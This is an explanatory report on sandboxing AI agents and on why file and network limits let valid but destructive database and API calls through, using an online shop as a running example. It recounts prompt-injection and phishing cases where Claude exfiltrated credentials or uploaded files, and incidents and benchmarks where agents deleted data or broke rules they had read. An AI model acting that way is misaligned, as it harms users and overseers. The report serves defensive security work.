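# What sandboxes contain for AI agents, and the valid but destructive calls they let through

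## Sandboxes, tool calls and business rules

An AI agent consists of a language model that issues tool calls and a program that carries them out. A tool call is a structured request to run a command, query a database or use another program's services through an API. Nobody can fully predict what a model will request, and a stranger's email or web page can steer it. People who deploy agents therefore often run the agent's code in a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network hosts the code can access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists typical limits: a restricted view of the filesystem, bounded network access, controlled environment variables and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them.

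Those limits protect the machine the code runs on and anything else the code might have reached from there. They don't enforce an organisation's business rules, which are conditions on the changes it allows to its data or services. Even in an excellent sandbox, an agent can use the database connection it needs for its work to delete invoices that the company must keep for seven years.

### A shop with three rules

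An online shop will serve as the example throughout. Its support agent reads customers' emails, writes short Python scripts and runs them in a sandbox. The sandbox has an egress allowlist, a list of the outside hosts that code inside it may connect to, and the shop has put two hosts on the list: the customer database and the refunds API. The shop also has three business rules:

1. The shop keeps every invoice for seven years.
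2. Every order belongs to a customer.
3. A refund never exceeds the order's value.

These rules are easy for a person to learn but awkward for software, because nobody can apply them by reading the request alone. Whether an invoice can be deleted depends on the date in its row. A customer record can be deleted only if no orders still refer to it. The refund rule depends on both the order's price and earlier refunds, since two €40 refunds on a €60 order each look fine alone but together exceed the price. Writing the rules into the prompt does not supply the facts needed to apply them. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) deals with breaches in which those facts never enter the model's context.

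### One action, from tool call to database row

Suppose customer 4182 asks the shop to close her account and delete all her data. Some of her invoices date from March 2023, so the shop has to keep them until March 2030, but the agent starts deleting them anyway.

When an AI agent deletes a record, the application around the model performs the deletion. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model's response contains the name of a tool and a set of arguments. The application extracts the arguments, performs the operation and sends back the result. The model's only information about the tool is the developer's description and the results that come back. In the shop, the argument is a Python script that deletes a customer's invoices with this database statement: `DELETE FROM invoices WHERE customer_id = 4182`.

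The agent program receives the full script and the conversation that led to it, so it is well placed to stop the call. But the standard loop doesn't check the script; it runs the tool, returns the output and repeats until the model makes no more tool calls. Searching the script for "DELETE" would help a little, but it would miss a script that assembles the statement from fragments or loads it from a file.

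Next, the script starts as a process inside the sandbox. It connects to the database, logs in with the credentials the shop gave it and passes the statement to a database library. If the connection uses encryption, the library encrypts the statement before it leaves the process.

To send the data, the process makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can block a process from opening a particular file or from using the network at all. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a filter that many sandboxes build on. The filter receives the system call's number and arguments, but it may not follow a pointer into the process's memory, so it can't read a database statement stored there. When the shop's script sends a statement, the filter receives a number standing for "send", a number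 for the connection, a memory address and a length. The harmless lookup `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer_id=4182` is 45 characters long, the same length as the deletion, so the filter has no basis for treating them differently. The same documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and leaves policy for logical behaviour to other mechanisms.

The traffic then reaches the proxy, which enforces the allowlist. The built-in proxy in the sandbox for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows or blocks connections based on the requested hostname and does not decrypt traffic. A proxy like this would find the database's hostname on the shop's list and open the connection. The shop could install a proxy that decrypts traffic, which would expose the text of the statement but still not the dates of the invoices.

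Only the database server has both the statement and the rows. It checks that the login is valid, that the statement parses, that this account may delete from this table, and that the deletion breaks no constraint the shop has declared. If the shop never declared its retention rule in the database, the server deletes the rows and returns the number deleted. That number goes back along the same path to the model as a success.

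Some actions bypass the sandbox. The shop could have given its agent a ready-made refund tool instead of letting scripts call the refunds API. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, while file tools and MCP servers (add-on programs that offer tools to an agent through a common protocol) run directly on the host. If the refund tool ran as an MCP server on the host, its calls would reach the API without passing through the sandbox. An operator can enclose these tools too by running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine. Anyone judging a deployment should therefore check which tools run inside the sandbox.

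### What can this code touch, and is this change allowed?

No component failed in the customer 4182 example. The file limits held, the proxy allowed a connection to an approved host, and the database ran a statement from an account with permission to make it. The sandbox limits what the code can access but doesn't check whether a given change is allowed, so someone has to build that check into a component that holds the relevant data.

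Before an agent starts, an administrator can list the directories and hosts it may reach. Whether it may make a particular change depends on what the database contains at that moment, and the answer can differ between two invoices in the same table. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this problem a semantic gap, meaning that people express a policy at one level of abstraction and the available enforcement works at another. Its example is the web browser. An operating system can restrict which files the browser writes, but only the browser can decide which cookies go to which site, because the operating system cannot interpret what happens in the layer above it. *AgentSight* (2025) encounters the same gap in monitoring agents, where it is hard to tell whether a cascade of system calls legitimately fulfils a plain-language request. *AgentKernel* (2026) offers, as intuition only,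 a comparison from network security, where a filter that inspects packets cannot detect SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input.

*AgenticOS* (2026) observes that system calls such as "open" and "connect" are neutral in isolation, and proposes basing the boundary for highly autonomous agents on whether an external effect conforms to the declared task. That test seems insufficient on its own. A script that can read the shop's password file is dangerous whatever its task, so limits on reach are still necessary, and *AgentKernel* keeps the operating system's enforcement as a backstop. An action can also conform to the task and still break the shop's rules. Customer 4182 asked the shop to remove everything, so deleting her invoices would conform to the task even if the rules require the shop to keep them.

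In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) gives an account of sandboxes that roughly matches the shop example. He writes that they catch attacks through code execution, file tampering, network exfiltration and abuse of computing resources. They do not enforce spending limits or lists of approved recipients, and they do not stop a legitimate-looking API call with harmful parameters if the call stays within the permitted scope. Uchibeke founded a company that works on authorisation for agents, so he has a commercial interest in this gap, but the trace from tool call to database row supports his account.

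In this report, a valid call is a well-formed, authenticated request that the receiving service accepts, even if it breaks a business rule. A destructive operation removes or overwrites data or resources in a way that is hard to reverse. The deletion of the invoices is a destructive operation carried out through a valid call.

Whether a valid call can do this sort of damage depends largely on the tool's design. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of an airline's cancellation tool that checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even when the rules forbid cancellation because of the fare class or a flight already taken. A permissive tool like this carries out any well-formed call and relies on the model to follow the rules. A self-enforcing tool checks the rules itself and returns an error when a call breaks one, so the data stays unchanged and the agent knows to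 try something else. When a permissive tool carries out the same call, it produces a silent wrong state, meaning data in a forbidden condition with no error reported.

### The other kind of sandbox

Software teams also use "sandbox" to mean a test environment, which is a copy of a system with invented or duplicated data where developers can try things without affecting the live system. Payment companies, for instance, offer sandbox accounts in which no real money moves.

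A test environment protects live data by keeping it elsewhere. A security sandbox limits what running code can do, but that code may well have a working login to the live database. A manager who hears that the support agent "runs in a sandbox" may therefore reasonably but wrongly assume it cannot hurt a real customer. The opposite confusion is also possible. An agent that works only on test data can't touch a real invoice, but if it runs unconfined on a developer's laptop, it may be able to read the developer's private keys.

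Some set-ups are both a security sandbox and a test environment. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents break workplace rules. Each trial ran in containers without internet access, and the agents worked with simulated company tools and records. When an agent is described as sandboxed, it is worth asking which credentials it has and whose data those credentials give access to.

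### Rules in a prompt

The easiest way to give an agent the shop's three rules is to write them into its instructions. This changes what agents do but doesn't enforce the rules, because the instructions are input to the model that decides on the call, and no other component uses them. Anthropic's guide to the instruction files that Claude Code reads, *How Claude remembers your project*, describes them as "context, not enforced configuration". To prevent an action whatever the model decides, the guide recommends a hook, which is code that runs before the tool does.

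How often agents follow a rule depends heavily on where it is written. Lee and colleagues built 97 scenarios in which an agent could not finish its task without breaking a rule, and ran them on 12 open models. When the user stated the rule in the request, the agents broke it in 4.7% of runs. When the rule was in an internal document that the task referred to, they broke it in 32.2%. The researchers then repeated the runs with instructions to keep going until the work was done, as many autonomous agents have, and sent agents back to work if they stopped early. The rates rose to 8.5% and 43.6%. The gap between document and request was widest for destructive actions, which is a problem for retention rules because they tend to be written in documents.

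The agents rarely broke rules out of ignorance. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations in the persistent runs, the agent had been shown the text of the rule before it first used any of the company's work tools. In a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down in its own reasoning 87 times. Violation rates for document rules under persistence ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models, so the choice of model matters a lot. But these scenarios force a conflict every time, so the percentages don't estimate how often a support agent would break a rule on an ordinary day.

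*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary office work. It gave agents routine tasks under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages and counted a trial as a pass only if the agent met every requirement. The best of thirty model configurations passed 36.2% of trials. The failures include omissions as well as forbidden acts, so the failure rate can't serve as a violation rate either. But in one recurring failure, agents carried out a check that the handbook required and then acted against its result. The shop should still write its rules in the prompt, since an agent that follows them wastes fewer calls, but it should not rely on them to protect the invoices.

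### Lampson's confinement problem

The theory behind sandboxes is older than AI agents, and from the start it set aside the question of whether a program's changes are correct. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service, a program that someone else wrote and the customer has no reason to trust. Lampson assumed that people already knew how to stop the service from reading or modifying anything the customer had not granted it access to. The service could still harm the customer by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking the customer's data to the service's owner.

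Lampson focused on leaks. His examples range from the obvious case of a service that writes the data to a file in its owner's directory to a program that signals to an accomplice by varying how heavily it loads the machine. The bill for the service can also carry information. The simplest remedy he considered was total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, but he rejected it as impractical. The shop's agent, for example, could not issue refunds if it were totally isolated. *Confinement Problem*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, defines the problem more broadly, as keeping processes from taking disallowed actions, and treats virtual machines and sandboxes as methods of confinement.

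Lampson saw no general technical solution, short of certifying the program, for a service that does the wrong thing with data it may legitimately use. He noted that the customer would at least still have the incorrect output and could use it as evidence to claim restitution. The shop has less evidence after a wrongful deletion, which leaves only a missing row and a report of success. Without a log or a backup, there may be nothing left to show that the invoice existed. Other work took up what Lampson had left aside, notably David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 integrity model for keeping commercial records correct and Norm Hardy's 1988 account of the "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own authority on somebody else's behalf.

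## Setting file, process and network limits, and what they stop

Lampson assumed that an operator could keep a program from accessing anything it hadn't been given permission to use. On today's computers, this takes several mechanisms, most of which are older than AI agents. The shop relies heavily on them because its agent runs scripts seconds after writing them, before anyone could review the code.

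The operating system needs to enforce the limits. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an agent program can inspect a command before it starts, but has no control over any process the command then launches. The operating system applies its limits to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

### How each mechanism works

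On Linux, sandboxes usually start with namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as the files, the other running processes or the network. Bubblewrap is a small program that creates namespaces for a command without administrator rights. For the shop, it could build a view in which the agent's working folder is writable, the system's programs are read-only and the folder of private keys doesn't exist. If a script tries to delete a system file, the kernel returns an error. A script in a network namespace with no connections can't reach the internet directly.

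Bubblewrap starts quickly and runs most Linux programs unchanged. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, reports that bubblewrap adds 50 milliseconds to each tool call. Bubblewrap's main weakness is that sandboxed code still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could expose the whole machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default security policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later also stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds an exception.

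Seccomp filters block whole kinds of system call, but they can't distinguish a database lookup from a deletion. They add very little delay, and each kind of call they block leaves less of the kernel for hostile code to attack. However, a strict filter can break a legitimate program. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange data. Without it, a sandboxed script may be able to pass work to a more powerful program outside the sandbox.

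Apple's equivalent, Seatbelt, comes with macOS and checks file and network operations against a set of rules when a process attempts them. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the company's sandbox runtime, a package that wraps any program in Seatbelt or bubblewrap and blocks changes to certain sensitive files. Because Seatbelt checks operations as they happen, the block on macOS also covers code repositories that the agent creates during a session. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of protected files at launch, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent clones later. Seatbelt adds 110 milliseconds per call in Unsloth's figures and, like bubblewrap, shares the host's kernel.

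gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the code and the real one. The substitute runs as an ordinary program, handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set to the host. Code that finds a flaw in gVisor still has to get past the host's kernel. In exchange, programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some that need unusual kernel features don't run at all. NVIDIA rates gVisor above sandboxes that fully share the kernel and below full virtualisation. Anthropic uses it for the code that Claude runs on claude.ai, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains.

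A virtual machine has its own kernel and gives the strongest separation of these options. It also takes the most work to set up and needs time to boot an operating system, although stripped-down versions called microVMs start faster. NVIDIA considers the extra time modest next to the time agents already spend waiting for the model. Anthropic found less obvious drawbacks with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, which first ran entirely inside a virtual machine. When the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent program out and left only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their monitoring software couldn't see inside the machine.

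None of this stops a script that loops forever or fills the memory. A virtual machine's fixed memory allotment protects the host, but a runaway script can still use all of it. On Linux, control groups cap the memory, processor time and number of processes that a group of programs may use. An operator who runs the agent's scripts in Docker containers can set all three caps with `docker run --memory=512m --cpus=1 --pids-limit=100`. If a script exceeds the memory cap, the kernel kills one of its processes. The processor cap only slows a script down, so an endless loop needs a time limit as well. The main difficulty is choosing the limits, because one that is too low also stops legitimate work.

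The last mechanism is the proxy that enforces the egress allowlist. Sandboxed code has no direct route to the network, and settings inside the sandbox direct programs to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the code can't alter it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys. The agent could also alter the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access if it had no file limits.

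Many programs, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, ignore proxy settings, so in Claude Code's sandbox they can't connect even to an allowed host. The shop's script would need a database library that can use a proxy, or a database that accepts queries over HTTPS. The shop could instead use a container with a firewall that permits connections to the database's address.

The shop's agent reads strangers' emails and runs unattended, so it probably shouldn't share a kernel with anything valuable. A microVM or a gVisor container, with resource caps and a short list of hosts it can reach, would suit it better. For a developer who works beside the agent on a laptop, bubblewrap or Seatbelt is more convenient.

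### Claude Code's defaults, and how Codex and Docker differ

Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Once it is on, the defaults restrict writing much more than reading. Anthropic's documentation, as it stood in October 2026, gives these defaults and the settings that tighten them:

| Situation | Default | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| A command writes a file | Allowed in the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added | `sandbox.filesystem.denyWrite` |
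| A command reads a file | Allowed on almost the whole disk, including credential files | `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` |
| A command contacts a new host | The user gets a prompt | `strictAllowlist` |
| The sandbox blocks a command | Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, usually after approval | `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` |
| The sandbox can't start | Commands run without it | `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` |

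The host list starts empty, but its effect depends on the permission mode. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands connect to any host the user hasn't denied, unless a strict list is in force. Someone who turns off prompts so that an agent can work overnight may therefore also give it access to the internet. When prompts are on, answering "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session. NVIDIA instead recommends requiring fresh approval every time, because one legitimate approval can make later abuse possible.

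If a user has already written a rule that allows a command, Claude Code can also retry that command outside the sandbox without prompting, so `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` is worth setting for any agent that works alone. An administrator can enforce this setting for a whole organisation, and can also require Claude Code to exit if the sandbox can't start.

Platform support varies between products. Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed on native Windows, so Windows users who want sandboxing need WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes a sandbox for OpenAI's coding agent that enforces file and network limits on Windows, macOS and Linux. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Copilot and Cursor also have built-in sandboxes.

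Docker's sandboxes run the agent in a microVM, which separates it from the host more strongly than Claude Code's built-in sandbox does, but their default network policy was looser. According to Docker's *Network policies*, as it stood in March 2026 when the feature was experimental, a new sandbox could reach the public internet but not private networks or the host. This default would not suit the shop, because it would block a database on the shop's internal network and permit uploads to any public website. The shop would have to switch to a policy that denies everything except named hosts. Docker called that policy "denylist mode" and the permissive one "allowlist mode", the reverse of common usage, so anyone reviewing such a deployment should check the actual rules.

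### Failures that these limits stop

The clearest benefit is protection against deletions outside the workspace. Agents have deleted users' home directories this way. Tom's Hardware covers one case in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* and another in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, where the agent mistook the directory for a temporary backup. In a sandbox that makes only a project folder writable, such a command fails with an error. However, Claude Code makes the directory it starts in writable, so someone who starts it in their home directory loses most of this protection.

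The write limit also protects shell start-up files such as `~/.bashrc`. A terminal runs the commands in that file each time it opens, so a line that an agent added there would later run outside the sandbox with all the user's rights. The agent's own configuration files pose the same danger, and they are often inside the project folder where the agent is supposed to work. NVIDIA therefore considers it mandatory to block writes to configuration files, wherever they are. Claude Code's sandbox protects a list of them even in folders where the agent has been granted write access.

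Sandboxed commands can read private keys unless someone has blocked the files that hold them. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so a fresh installation leaves SSH keys and cloud passwords readable. Once those files are blocked, the kernel stops a script from reading them, whether it uses `cat`, Python or a program it has just compiled.

The proxy blocks uploads to unlisted hosts unless someone approves the host. Memory, process and time limits, where they are set, contain runaway processes. For example, if a container permits only 100 processes, a script that would otherwise start copies of itself until the machine froze can't harm the rest of the shop's systems.

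### The phishing exercise of February 2026

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, Anthropic tested an attack that arrives through the user. A researcher sent an employee a phishing email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step asked Claude to read the file holding Amazon cloud credentials, encode its contents and send them to an outside address. The employee launched the prompt. Across 25 runs of the prompt, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

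These numbers describe one prompt, so they don't give a general success rate for such attacks. The same article reports that on a benchmark of prompt injection, where attackers try to slip instructions to the agent, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. The phishing prompt succeeded much more often because the instructions came from the user, so Anthropic's model-level defences, which look for departures from what the user wants, had nothing to detect. The article adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

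Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment could have stopped the attack, with a network limit that blocks the upload whatever the reason for it and a file limit that keeps the credentials out of reach. This seems right for the moment of the attack, since both limits work even if no one recognises that the request is malicious.

The default settings would have provided only part of that protection. Even with the sandbox on, a command could have read the credentials, because most of the disk is readable. The upload would have triggered a prompt about a new host, but the employee answering it already believed the email. To avoid relying on that employee's decision, an administrator would need to block access to the credentials file and set a strict host list in advance.

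### The 48,000 deleted files

A sandbox can't protect files in a folder where the agent has permission to delete. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from his live project in 103 seconds. He was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told the agent to change only copies and leave the original environment alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the test copy, known as the mirror.

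*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The agent's script followed them and deleted the live files they led to. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository.

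All of this comes from the developer's own account, which nobody has independently confirmed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the Reddit post has since been deleted. Neither Antipov nor InternetUA reports whether a sandbox was on. The project was on Windows, where Claude Code's built-in sandbox works only if the developer runs the agent in WSL2 and enables the sandbox there, so the agent probably ran without one.

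A sandbox would have saved the files only if the live project lay outside the writable area. The operating system would then have checked each file's real location and refused to delete it, even though the script had reached it through a link. If the mirror and the originals shared one writable folder, the sandbox would have allowed all 55,550 deletions.

Developers can set finer limits by mounting folders separately. A mount makes a folder from the host available inside a sandbox or virtual machine, and each mount can have its own permissions. The developer could have mounted the originals read-only and the mirror read-write, which would have enforced his instruction to leave the originals alone.

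Claude Cowork also offers a mount that permits reading and writing but not deletion. This is useful because ordinary Unix permissions generally let anyone who can add files to a folder also remove them. The shop could use such a mount for a folder where its agent saves PDF copies of invoices. It would still need a backup, since a script that can write to a file may be able to erase its contents. Anthropic also warns that software has to work out where a link leads before it checks whether the path is allowed.

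### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Blocking a key file in the sandbox doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of allowed hosts doesn't limit the WebFetch tool, which retrieves web pages. Both tools follow separate permission rules, so an administrator who wants to keep the agent away from a file or host has to set those rules too.

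Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Users can also exempt commands from the sandbox, and may have to, because some tools don't work inside it. Anthropic warns that a broad exemption for Docker covers everything Docker can do. If an exempted command runs a file from the working directory, the agent can rewrite that file and then run it outside the sandbox.

An operator who doesn't want a container or virtual machine can run the whole agent inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended runs.

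Some tools may run outside the virtual machine even in a product built around one. Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's local MCP servers out of its virtual machine because they were harder to audit inside it, broke when the machine updated and sometimes needed local programs such as databases. A database connector is the sort of tool the shop would install. Remote connectors run on someone else's computer, where the shop's sandbox has no effect.

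Sandbox software also has flaws of its own, so operators need to keep it up to date and avoid relying on a single layer.

### A short test

An operator can check most of these limits in a few minutes. The agent has to run the test commands, because commands a person types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If the agent offers to retry a failed command without the sandbox, the operator should decline.

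1. **Writing outside the workspace.** Run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which tries to create a file in the home directory. It should fail, unless the home directory is meant to be writable.
2. **Reading a blocked file.** Put a fake key in a directory that the agent shouldn't read, then have the agent open it with `cat` and again with its file-reading tool. Both attempts should fail.
3. **Contacting an unlisted host.** Run `curl https://example.com`, which should fail. Then have the agent contact a listed host, which should work. If neither works, the network may simply be down.
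4. **Using too much memory or time.** In a container with a 512 MB cap, run `python3 -c "x = b'x' * 2_000_000_000"`, which asks for about 2 GB. The kernel should kill it. Then run `sleep 3600` and check that the time limit ends it.
5. **Deleting inside the workspace.** Run `touch probe.txt && rm probe.txt` in the working directory. With an ordinary writable mount this will succeed, so anything valuable in that directory needs a copy that the agent can't reach.

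## Working out what an allowed connection lets through

A listed host should respond in the test above, but a response only confirms that the agent can connect. What the agent can do there depends on the host's functions and the agent's credentials, neither of which is listed in an allowlist.

The shop listed the refunds API so that its agent could issue refunds. Suppose the same API also lets clients look up old refunds, delete refund records and change the bank account that refunds are paid from. The proxy only checks whether the API's hostname is on the list when a script requests a connection. After that it passes data in both directions, and the API's server accepts or rejects each request. If the shop's key is valid for all four functions, one entry on the list lets the agent use all four. The agent can also use any functions at that hostname that need no key, such as a public contact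 form.

### A look-up and a deletion on the same API

Suppose refund 881 returned €40 on a €60 order, and one script looks up the refund while another deletes its record. The look-up is harmless, but the deletion could cost the shop money because its refund limit depends on earlier refunds. Without the record, the order appears to have the full €60 left to refund.

| What a check has to go on | Look-up | Deletion |
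|---|---|---|
| Address and port | 203.0.113.20, port 443 | The same |
| Hostname | `refunds.example` | The same |
| HTTP method and path | `GET /refunds/881` | `DELETE /refunds/881` |
| Request body | Empty | Empty |
| Effect on the data | None | Removes the record of a €40 refund |

A simple firewall filters connections by address and port, and a proxy like Claude Code's filters them by hostname. HTTPS encrypts the method, path and body, so only the server or a proxy that decrypts traffic can read them.

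The method, the first word of an HTTP request, gives the request's general type, and the path identifies the record or function. A rule that permits only GET requests would let the look-up through and stop the deletion. This improves on hostname filtering, but it depends on the API's developers following the usual conventions. Some APIs delete records through requests such as `POST /refunds/881/delete`, and a few change data in response to a GET.

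The body is empty in this example, but it matters for other requests. A refund request usually has the amount in the body, so a check that reads only the method and path can't distinguish a €4 refund from a €4,000 one.

Even the full request doesn't show whether the deletion is acceptable. Deleting refund 881 is fine if it's a draft that a colleague entered by mistake and never paid out, but the request would be identical if the refund had been paid.

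Hostname filtering can also fail because the proxy relies on a hostname supplied by the client, as Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns. Code in the sandbox may therefore be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one through it, a technique called domain fronting. Docker points out that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` permits access to everything on it, including other users' content, and that an agent could use it to send data out. An operator who adds the domain for downloads may also have allowed uploads to a stranger's repository.

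### GraphQL and SQL

Method rules don't work well for GraphQL, a query language for APIs in which the client writes out what it wants in the body of the request. A GraphQL server usually has a single path, to which clients send everything by POST. If the refunds API used GraphQL, the look-up might be `query { refund(id: 881) { amount } }` and the deletion `mutation { deleteRefund(id: 881) { id } }`. Both would arrive as `POST /graphql`, so a rule based on method and path would have to allow both or block both, and blocking both would make the API unusable. Some servers also accept queries by GET, and for those a GET-only rule can still allow reads while blocking writes.

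The word `mutation` marks operations meant to change data, so a proxy that blocked every request with that word in its body would also block the refunds the agent needs to issue. The proxy would have to parse each request, which can contain several deletions, and compare every operation in it with a list of permitted ones. Some clients send only a short identifier for a stored query, so the proxy would also need a copy of the stored queries. Remote MCP servers raise the same difficulty, since every tool call goes to one address by POST with the tool's name in the body.

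SQL, the language of most business databases, has no methods or paths at all. A script logs in once and then sends its statements over one connection, where look-ups and deletions differ only in their text. A filter that understands the database's protocol can read that text, but the first word is a poor guide to what a statement does:

- `SELECT purge_customer(4182)` starts like a look-up but runs a function stored in the database, which may delete rows.
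- `WITH gone AS (DELETE FROM invoices WHERE customer_id = 4182 RETURNING *) SELECT count(*) FROM gone` deletes the invoices and returns how many there were. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, accepts it.
- `UPDATE invoices SET total = 0` leaves every invoice in place and wipes out the amounts.

### The argument from identical views

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, give a general reason for these failures. The paper goes on to propose a system that holds back an agent's changes until it has checked the whole task, but the argument stands without it:

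1. An agent's work forms a history, H, which is a sequence of events such as observations, tool calls, results, approvals and changes to data.
2. Whether a change may take effect at time t depends on the user's current intent, the authority the agent has been given and the policy in force. The paper writes these constraints as C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t). A history is forbidden if some change in it takes effect in breach of them.
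3. A control mechanism, M, receives only part of the history. The paper calls this part a projection and writes it π_M(H). A hostname proxy's projection is little more than a list of hostnames and connection times.
4. Two histories, H and H′, are indistinguishable to M when π_M(H) = π_M(H′).
5. If H is forbidden, H′ is allowed and the two are indistinguishable to M, then M can't reliably decide whether the change should take effect.

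The last step follows because a mechanism can base its decision only on what it receives. If it always treats the same input the same way, it allows both changes or blocks both, so it is wrong about one of them. Making the decision random doesn't help, because a mechanism that allows such a change with probability p lets the forbidden one through with probability p and blocks the allowed one with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to 1.

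So the argument is valid, but it applies only where such a pair of histories exists, and a reviewer has to find one for each mechanism and rule. For the shop this is easy. Suppose customer 4182's invoices dated from March 2015 instead of March 2023, so that the seven years were over. The agent could run the same script and send the same statement to the same host, and this time the deletion would be allowed. (This stretches the paper's definition slightly, by counting rows that were in the database before the agent started as part of the history.)

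In the paper's example, the missing fact is something the agent did earlier. An agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is routine. The message may go out only if the summary reveals nothing derived from the key, but a filter that checks only the message doesn't have the logs to compare it with. Searching for the exact key won't find it if the agent has encoded or paraphrased it.

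An operator can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to adopt a stricter rule that the mechanism can apply. If the shop forbids its agent to delete any invoice, even an expired one, both histories are forbidden and the mechanism no longer has to tell them apart. A person then has to delete the expired invoices, which seems like little extra work. The other is to give the mechanism more of the history, for instance by having it look up the invoice dates before it allows or blocks a deletion.

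If forbidden changes are rare, a mechanism that allows everything will nearly always be right. That may be good enough for mistakes the shop can undo, but it is a poor reason to allow permanent deletions.

### What a decrypting proxy adds

The obvious way to address the limits of hostname filtering is to use a proxy that decrypts traffic. The operator installs the proxy's own certificate authority in the sandbox so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy decrypts each request, applies its rules, encrypts the request again and sends it on. Claude Code lets operators replace its built-in proxy with one that does this, and Anthropic recommends doing so for anyone who needs stronger guarantees than hostname checks provide.

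Decrypting traffic is only useful if someone writes rules for the contents. Docker's sandbox proxy decrypted HTTPS by default in March 2026, but its rules matched only hosts, ports and ranges of IP addresses. Some programs also refuse any certificate except the one they expect. Docker offers a bypass that lets their encrypted traffic through uninspected, so a reviewer should ask for the list of bypassed hosts. The proxy would also be a problem for the shop because it blocks all protocols except HTTP and HTTPS, including ordinary database connections.

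Suppose the shop solves all this and its proxy can read every statement. The agent, tidying up old accounts, sends `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2020-01-01'`. The text doesn't show whether the statement will remove three customers or 30,000, because the database works out which rows match only when it runs the statement. The text also doesn't show whether the database will delete those customers' orders and invoices, as some databases are set up to do. The proxy doesn't have the shop's retention rule either, unless someone has written it into the proxy.

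Decryption is therefore enough to enforce rules that depend only on the request, such as "the agent may not call the delete function" or "no single refund above €100". The shop's three business rules all depend on stored data, so enforcing them takes more than decryption.

### Files that left through a permitted API

Claude Cowork had a data leak of the kind that decrypting traffic can stop. Its allowlist included Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. In Anthropic's account of the case, which an outside party reported, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to the API. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. The files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account, although the sandbox had worked as designed.

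Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as a grant of capabilities than as a filter on destinations, which is how the company had thought of it. An attacker can try to use every function reachable through a permitted domain. In this case, permission to contact the API included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account.

The company fixed this with a proxy that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a key that arrived in a file. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content, because those fetches could reach hosts that the sandbox's own list excludes.

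The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other API client. The attacker's key was valid, so the upload looked like an ordinary customer's. The argument from identical views applies here too, but this time the server lacks the deciding fact. A check closer to the data doesn't always have more of the relevant information. For example, the shop's database has the invoice dates but may not record whether a deletion began with a customer's request or with an instruction hidden in an email.

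Logs have a similar limit. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call.

### Unintended actions on real websites

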